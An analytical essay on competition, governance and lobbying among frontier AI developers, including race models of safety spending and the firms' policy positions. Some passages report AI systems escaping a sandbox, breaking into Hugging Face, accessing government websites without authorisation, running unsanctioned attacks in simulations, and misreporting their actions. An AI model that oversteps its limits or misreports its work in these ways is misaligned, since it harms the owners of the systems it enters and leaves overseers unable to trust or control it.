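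But the same structure would protect the founders just as well if they became reckless. They can cast the Class F vote however they like, and Zuckerberg has used similar stock to keep control of Meta, which has no comparable mission. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the purpose was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Founders of all kinds want that protection, and Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. KSL reports that Anthropic also uses an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

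Anthropic's structure protects it strongly against shareholders but much less against its founders. The trust could still restrain the founders, because its four directors can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get Altman back, but if Mowshowitz is right about the S-1, Anthropic's employees could join the founders in a vote to overrule the trust. Many of those employees have most of their wealth in the company's shares, so they would not be impartial judges of a costly delay. A structure designed only to protect the mission would probably have given the trust the final word on safety, or at least set a date on which the founders' control expires.

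Investors and suppliers can also put pressure on Anthropic without voting. The company owes $70.7 billion for computing in the year after September 2026. If the founders withheld a new model for six months and the company lost $20 billion of revenue, nobody could vote them out, but Anthropic would still have to pay those bills. It could do so with the money it has raised from investors, at least for a year or two. For now, that money may do more than the founders' voting power to let the company put safety before sales.

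## How competition affects spending on safety

Even a developer with plenty of cash and patient shareholders can lose customers and staff to a rival that spends less on safety. Testing a model for another month delays its release, and chips used for safety experiments aren't available to train the next model. Researchers have mostly studied this pressure by modelling AI development as a race.

### Two teams and one prize

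*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known race model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, set by luck, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

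There are n teams, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and µ. When µ is large, ability decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses

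s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or full safety if the result is above 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each settles on 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. To see why, suppose both teams start at 0.8 and one considers dropping to 0.79. That raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it was already going to win half the time, and in those cases its AI is now slightly less likely to work, which costs it 0.005. Cutting safety pays, the other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the cost.

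Both teams end up worse off. The payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each an expected payoff of 0.25 at this level of safety, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share extraordinary profits, would lower e by making losing less painful.

The table gives the chance of disaster at µ = 1, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

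| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In this model, danger increases with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, it also increases when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just enough that the runner-up doesn't think it worthwhile to compete. The leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so with a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, it takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. Frontier developers are probably closest to the case where capabilities are public, because customers can compare released models within days.

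Adding teams can occasionally improve safety. If teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, a weak and therefore reckless team is unlikely to beat several others. But Armstrong and colleagues generally recommend encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI's leaders, however, write in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

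### Models that change the conclusions

In the two-team example, a team gains by cutting safety even if it is certain that its rival will take every precaution, so trust doesn't help. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, describes a similar race to the bottom, in which companies might cut safety until even the winner barely benefits. But it argues that companies can sometimes escape this race. If each would prefer to be careful as long as the others are, they mainly need good reasons to trust one another.

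*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast developers advance AI capabilities. Each developer always uses 5% of its compute for safety and decides how much to use for making models more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning it.

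A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25%. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and is 7.5%. The prize is half of the industry's value, so π is 50%. With three developers (N = 3), the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or 8.25%. If a single rule bound all three, a reduction of only 0.25% would be enough. The threshold is much higher in a race because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates and hopes to take the prize from the others.

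In Gan's model, when three developers race, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two developers, it lasts 28 months and the chance is 53%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not estimates of the actual risk. The comparisons between cases are more useful. If every developer had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because they would all also race harder. If one developer slowed down alone, its rivals would only partly match it, so most of the benefit of a common rule would be lost.

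Gan's results also complicate the earlier finding that information is dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which produced that finding, teams learn who is ahead but can't use each other's work. In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, publication would slow development less, because companies publish late and keep some research private. It would also benefit foreign rivals.

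Fear of catastrophe may not slow a race much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which companies race however large the catastrophe would be. A company has less reason to hold back if a rival's mistake would ruin it anyway. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development, but the results did not support the prediction about how the level of risk would affect their choices. Participants had far less at stake than executives do, but their behaviour fits the idea that weaker teams take more risks.

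### The cost of delay without rivals

These race models leave out investors and compute contracts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careful team loses nothing except some of its chance of winning. Gan includes a modest cost of waiting but leaves out revenue from customers.

Suppose again that withholding a model for six months cost Anthropic $20 billion in revenue. That loss is about 0.22% of its IPO valuation per month, almost as much as Gan's discount rate. Adding it to that rate would raise the threshold for three racing developers only from 8.25% to 8.9%, but would nearly double the threshold under a common rule, from 0.25% to 0.47%. Financial pressure would therefore give a company a reason to hurry even without rivals.

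The pressure is much greater on a company that, like OpenAI, needs new money soon. If a delay in releasing an AI model put investors off, OpenAI might struggle to pay its bills, including the payments due under its compute contracts. In a more detailed version of the race model, a team would drop out when its money ran out, and a team close to that point would have little reason to be careful.

The models also omit some reasons to be careful that have nothing to do with catastrophe. Business customers avoid unreliable products, victims can sue, and researchers can leave for an employer they respect more.

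### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei thinks these reasons can be strong enough to make competition push companies toward safety instead of away from it. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful developer could make the whole industry safer. One company could show that a safety practice is workable, and rivals would then adopt it for fear of losing out. He calls this a "Race to the Top," by which he doesn't mean that good people should hurry to build AI before bad people do.

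Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that other companies can use, and detailed risk analyses that help the public judge the industry. Amodei accepts that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks people underestimate these opposing effects because nobody organises them.

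Suppose careful teams in the two-team example attract better staff and more customers, and so recover a quarter of the speed they lose by taking precautions. Each team then gains less by cutting safety, and both settle on a safety level of 0.67 instead of 0.5. If they recovered half of the lost speed, both would take every precaution. Careful teams don't have to recover all of the lost speed for the race to end, but a small reputational benefit would not be enough.

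The best evidence for Amodei's argument would be a rival adopting an expensive safety practice after losing recruits or customers because it lacked one, and before any government asked for it. Evidence against it would include rivals copying only the cheap practices, or Anthropic weakening its own rules because others hadn't adopted them.

The evidence so far is hard to interpret. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous its models are, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. This order fits Amodei's account. But *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay based on Amodei's interviews and writings, points out that the companies could have adopted similar policies because they faced similar pressure from regulators. Britain's government had asked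 the leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. More recently, Anthropic volunteered to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and the White House then advocated similar steps across the industry. If OpenAI or Google now does the same, it may be following Anthropic or the White House.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field." He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic, but *Two Anthropics* suggests comparing how quickly capabilities and safety practices spread between companies. It judges that capabilities were spreading faster as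 of May 2026.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

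The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, not a fifth of its future compute. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, that amount would be only about 2% of its total two years later. The promise would have taken a large share of OpenAI's compute mainly in the first year, when the safety team reported that it did not have enough.

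Competition is a plausible explanation, because OpenAI needed chips to serve ChatGPT's users and train its next models while Google and Anthropic were catching up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mentions that safety researchers who resigned from leading developers that year worried that release schedules were taking priority over safety. But a company without rivals would also have been tempted to give scarce chips to paying customers. Internal politics may have mattered too, because Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, after which the team had a much weaker advocate. The promise was also only an announcement, so the team had no way to enforce it.

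### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies have allowed them to change their requirements in response to competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a similar exception. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the danger if another company was already endangering the world.

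That reasoning may be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 5% annual chance of a catastrophic attack, and each further unprotected model adds half a percentage point. Four more companies could each call their contribution small while together raising the chance to 7%. A reasonable defence of the clauses is that if a careful company kept expensive safeguards while customers moved to a careless one, the careful company would lose influence and the world might be no safer. OpenAI's duty to announce any change would at least make it difficult for the company to quietly use a rival as an excuse.

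Anthropic made a bigger change in early 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but Fortune describes the company as significantly less constrained by its own rules. *Two Anthropics* cites a report in Time that the new framework is non-binding.

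Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for the revision. It also blamed a changed political landscape, and at the time it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the limits it placed on military use of Claude. The original promise may also have been too difficult to keep, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model is safe. Whatever the reason, the revision is evidence against a strong version of the race to the top, because Anthropic loosened its rule after rivals had failed to make equally strict promises.

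Anthropic has promised to keep up if OpenAI and Google improve their safeguards. But if all three companies only match each other, they could remain at a low level of safety as easily as at a high one. Raising that level would still require one of them to improve its safeguards before the others do.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer accepting a competitive disadvantage. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it was holding the model back, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported its actions (Kanchwala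 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. If the delay cost OpenAI a tenth of its revenue for six weeks, that would be about $580 million, or roughly 5% of its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter. The actual cost may have been higher, since OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed roughly flat for two months that autumn, but the company was also cutting prices then.

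Recent incidents probably explain much of OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. Competition alone would predict a release, especially with Anthropic earning more revenue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from the break-in that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training again in September, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

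OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. A business can't safely give its files to an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Altman had said two weeks earlier that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The case shows that a developer under heavy competitive and financial pressure will sometimes wait, but not what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and its safety researchers distrusted.

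Jackson doubts that OpenAI's decision was a publicity stunt, though some people will suspect it was, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk about AI safety. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company was free to make it. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, remained available even though Britain's AI Security Institute found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson expects Google, SpaceXAI and Meta to be most tempted to ignore safety concerns, because they are behind.

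### Automating research to keep up

As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can build better AI. Gan's scenario helps explain why a developer might think so. In it, better models do more of the work over time, so research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a developer three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished.

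The same acceleration leaves less time for safety research when it matters most. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Amodei now wants legal speed limits to prevent it. These positions are compatible if Anthropic means to automate most of its research while people still direct it, but competition would make that boundary hard to respect, because a company that kept people in charge of every important step would be slower than one that didn't.

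Anthropic tells investors that it is pursuing automated research because of competition, but that is probably not the only reason. Automated research would save money and improve products even for a company with no rivals, and Amodei expected AI to speed up AI research well before the company went public. Technology companies also routinely warn in their prospectuses that they could fall behind.

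A month after filing the S-1, Anthropic slowed down unilaterally. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no particular security incident had prompted it. He also announced a short waiting period before Anthropic uses new models to improve later ones. At the recent pace measured by METR, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks. The delay was therefore a sacrifice if rivals kept going, and it is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's view that stopping alone helps nobody. But Anthropic had plenty of cash after its IPO, so it could afford the delay more easily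 than OpenAI could.

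## What the companies ask of governments

A developer that slows down falls less far behind if the law makes its rivals slow down too, so a careful company has a reason to ask for regulation. But frontier developers also ask governments to override state laws, make data centres cheaper to build and let them train models on copyrighted work. Those measures would save them money whether or not AI transforms the economy.

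### Who decides when a model is safe to release

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain scale. OpenAI had the strongest public model at the time, so licensing would probably have been a bigger obstacle for newcomers than for OpenAI. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. A few months earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a cheap model that rivalled OpenAI's best.

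OpenAI had also lobbied privately for lighter rules in Europe. In a 2022 paper for European officials, it argued that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The final Act did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same outcome, so OpenAI's lobbying may have made little difference.

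OpenAI's position changed twice more in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint the company published in June, proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, lead federal testing of frontier models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, supported giving the work to a civilian agency to ensure that testing "does not become a licensing regime." That week, Altman urged lawmakers to fund the testing and reject approval requirements, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. By 10 September, OpenAI wanted mandatory rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates," according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Such a gate might only require a developer to finish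 its tests before a launch, or it might also let a regulator stop the launch, a power Altman had called disastrous.

Each of these positions suited OpenAI at the time. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and by September Congress was drafting legislation anyway, so OpenAI stood to gain by helping to write it. But the break-in was also new evidence about the danger, and OpenAI could have sincerely changed its mind because of it.

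Anthropic has consistently moved towards asking for stricter rules. It supported transparency laws in 2025, and in June 2026 it asked for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that outside testers check every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers. Amodei says Anthropic didn't ask for this earlier because rules written too soon can miss the real risks. He thinks a fixed list of requirements would very likely lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on the least important ones.

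A government power to block releases could cost Anthropic a lot, since it has the strongest public models. But the company might still gain overall, because it already pays for much of this testing and its rivals would have to pay for it too.

Small developers would find the cost harder to bear. If a full set of tests cost $20 million, Anthropic would take less than three hours to earn that much at its third-quarter rate, while MiniMax would have needed more than three months in 2025. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by setting a threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. At the speed and chip price of the earlier example, that training would cost about $220 million. The bill's requirements also depend on the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports,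 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Senators went further in a September draft bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But Congress has been slow to act. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

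### Overriding the states

The states have written most American AI safety law because Congress has passed so little. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the main state laws and to an attempt to stop states from making more.

| Measure | What it would do | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | Require safety tests and a way to shut models down; let the state sue over serious harm | Opposed it and said the federal government should act instead | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
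| SB 53, California, 2025 | Require published safety frameworks and incident reports | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead; praised the law in 2026 | Supported it |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Similar to SB 53 | Praised it in 2026 | Supported it |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Add independent audits | Praised it | Supported it |
| Ten-year halt to state AI laws, defeated in 2025 | Stop states from regulating AI | Had asked for federal preemption that March | Opposed it |

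Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI.

OpenAI has asked for federal preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state laws on AI. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the company's stated reason was that state rules risked "bogging down innovation" and undermining American leadership. State legislatures were then considering more than 781 AI bills. A developer that had to satisfy 50 different sets of audits would waste money, some of which could have gone to safety.

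The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that effect.

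By June 2026, OpenAI was treating the states as allies, and in that month's blueprint it proposed a national framework that would build on their safety laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which states copy one another's laws until they have in effect created a national standard that Congress can adopt. Lehane praises California, New York and Illinois but warns other states against "policy creep." Those three states had already enacted their laws, so OpenAI gave up little by accepting them, and it would gain if no state went further. In the blueprint, OpenAI also asked Congress to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks."

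How much preemption helps a developer depends on what replaces the state laws. Suppose a state requires an audit every year and Congress requires one every two years. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state's rule is void, but if it is a floor, developers still have to follow the stricter state rule. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged an earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to be the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the draft would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

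The industry has mostly been losing this argument. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year halt to state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump created a Justice Department task force by executive order in December to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." But Broadband Breakfast reports that in November the Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, announced that the bill would become a floor. A company that only wanted to avoid contradictory rules could live with that if most states adopted similar laws, but one that wanted weaker rules would lose most of what it had hoped to gain.

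### Chips, copying and China

Anthropic has pushed harder than any other developer to keep advanced chips out of China. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries.

Restricting chip sales to China would also help Anthropic commercially. Chinese developers with fewer chips would find it harder to catch up, so Anthropic could charge high prices for longer. In a shortage, the chips that Nvidia couldn't sell in China would also become available to American buyers. But Anthropic's position offends Nvidia, one of its suppliers and shareholders. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Amodei said at Davos that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear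 weapons to North Korea.

Nvidia opposes strict export controls, a position more plainly in its interest because it would lose a large market. It argues that the controls encourage China to build its own chips, which may well be true. It has also promoted "sovereign AI," the idea that every country should have its own AI infrastructure. The AI Now Institute sees this as a way for Nvidia to find customers other than the big American cloud companies.

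OpenAI and Anthropic also want the government to act against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. They describe it as a security problem because it lets Chinese developers get around export limits on chips. But American developers want to train on other people's work without permission. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the government to protect such training as fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and argued that national security required it. Google also asked for a copyright exception.

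Together, the two requests would give developers cheap access to other people's writing and protect their own models' output. They can be reconciled, because distillation on this scale breaks a contract and often involves fake accounts, while reading a lawfully bought book does neither. But developers have not always bought the books, and in June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, a third of its revenue that year.

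The companies' positions on rules for open-weight models depend on what they sell. Meta spent years giving its models away and opposing restrictions on them, although Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about which ones it released. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the government to consider banning some Chinese models, many of which are open-weight and compete with its own on price. Anthropic wants the same tests for any model above the compute threshold. In practice, this would be much harder on open models, because a company can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. That is a real safety problem, and solving it would also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

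Companies cite rivalry with China to support very different requests. The AI Now Institute found that industry had used the idea of an arms race since the mid-2010s to resist regulation, including a federal privacy law and antitrust reforms. More recently, companies have also used it to justify subsidies and public investment. They reason that if the US has to win, rules that slow developers are dangerous and the state should help them build.

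A company can consistently want both, since governments have often subsidised and protected industries they considered vital in wartime. But the same premise could also justify strict security rules, because a lead is worth little if China can steal the models. Amodei argues for something similar, combining export controls with mandatory testing and protection for model weights. Fear of China therefore doesn't settle what the policy should be. The argument is more persuasive when a company uses it to support a rule that would cost the company money.

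### Power, tax credits and the word "backstop"

Developers have asked for faster permits and more electricity since data centre space with power became harder to get than chips. In July 2025, Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028, and asked for quicker approval of power lines and data centres. That October, OpenAI urged the US government to help add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the US 51.

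Other electricity customers may pay for some of this. American Affairs argues that local taxpayers already subsidise data centres and that utilities have passed much of the cost of powering them on to nearby households. Amodei thinks AI companies should absorb these price increases, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. The pledge runs against its immediate interest, but the expense is small compared with the price of chips, and it may reduce local opposition, which can stop a data centre. In September 2026, the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of new power.

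The clearest link between compute contracts and a policy request came on 5 November 2025. OpenAI had signed contracts worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its annualised revenue was around $20 billion. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking for help from banks, private equity and perhaps the government. She described the government's part as a backstop, "the guarantee that allows the financing to happen," and said it would lower the cost of borrowing and let companies borrow more against the same chips.

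A guarantee would be valuable because OpenAI has no credit rating. Suppose a partner borrows $30 billion for a data centre that OpenAI will rent. Lenders might want 9% interest if repayment depends on OpenAI, but 6% if the government guarantees the loan. The guarantee then saves the partner $900 million a year in interest, and OpenAI can negotiate a lower rent. If the partner has a 10% chance of defaulting, and lenders would then recover only half their money, taxpayers take on an expected loss of $1.5 billion. The government would record no spending when it signed, which makes such guarantees politically tempting.

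Within hours, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that her use of the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

Friar may simply have chosen the wrong word, but OpenAI was already seeking government support. Nine days earlier, it had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and the companies that make servers and electrical equipment. In the same letter it suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. OpenAI withdrew the word "backstop" but kept asking for public money that would lower its computing costs. Altman later defended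 the tax credit and said it was very different from guaranteeing OpenAI's debts. He was right, since a company gets the credit whether or not it later fails. But if the credit covered the full $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, it would be worth $13.3 billion to the owner.

### Too important to fail

Critics took the episode as evidence that OpenAI expected a rescue. The AI Now Institute had argued earlier in 2025 that the arms race made AI companies too big and too strategically important to fail. It also noted that OpenAI had threatened to move its business elsewhere if the government did not support it.

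An expected rescue can change a company's behaviour even if nobody has promised one. Lenders charge less interest if they think the government will step in, so the company can sign larger contracts, and its failure would then do more damage. Banks benefited from this expectation before the 2008 financial crisis.

Sacks responded to the bailout talk by saying that the US had at least five major frontier developers and that others would take the place of any that failed. This is a good answer if OpenAI fails because customers prefer Claude, but a weaker one if the whole industry has overestimated demand, because OpenAI's rivals and suppliers would then be in trouble at the same time. Even then, the government could keep strategically important data centres running under new owners and let the shareholders lose their money, so national importance may be a reason to save the equipment without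 being a reason to save its investors.

### Anthropic's refusal and what it cost

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the strongest evidence that revenue doesn't always determine a frontier developer's politics. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), whose account follows a later court opinion.

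Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Claude a "significant supply chain risk," and his department ordered its removal within 180 days. The designation was narrower than his earlier threat to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Carrying out that threat would have been far more serious for Anthropic than losing a $200 million contract, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors as well as its main suppliers of computing power.

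Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two different laws. In August, a federal district court in California largely sided with the company and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it, as Nolan reports. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

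The direct cost of refusing has been modest so far. The whole contract was worth about 2% of Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025, and that run rate had grown fivefold by May. Refusing also brought some benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store that weekend, and many of Anthropic's staff would have been dismayed if it had given in. OpenAI, which agreed terms with the Pentagon almost immediately, lost some users over it.

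Anthropic couldn't have counted on any of this when it refused. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and risked a fight with a government that regulates it, buys from its suppliers and can frighten its customers. In its S-1, it tells investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also warns that its political advocacy may provoke retaliation, as the August ruling indicated it already had.

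Amodei has since asked Congress to write similar limits into law. He wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the US and an end to government purchases of bulk personal data for surveillance. A law would bind OpenAI and Google too, so Anthropic would no longer lose contracts for refusing the Pentagon's terms. But a company interested only in revenue probably would have accepted those terms.

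The table sets out the requests of four developers. Positions date from 2026 unless it gives another year.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or licensing | Mandatory testing before release, with independent audits | Mandatory outside testing, with government power to block releases | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) |
| Preemption | Wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety | Wants federal rules; opposed the ten-year halt to state laws (2025) | Asked for preemption (2025) | Has funded campaigns against restrictive state laws (2025) |
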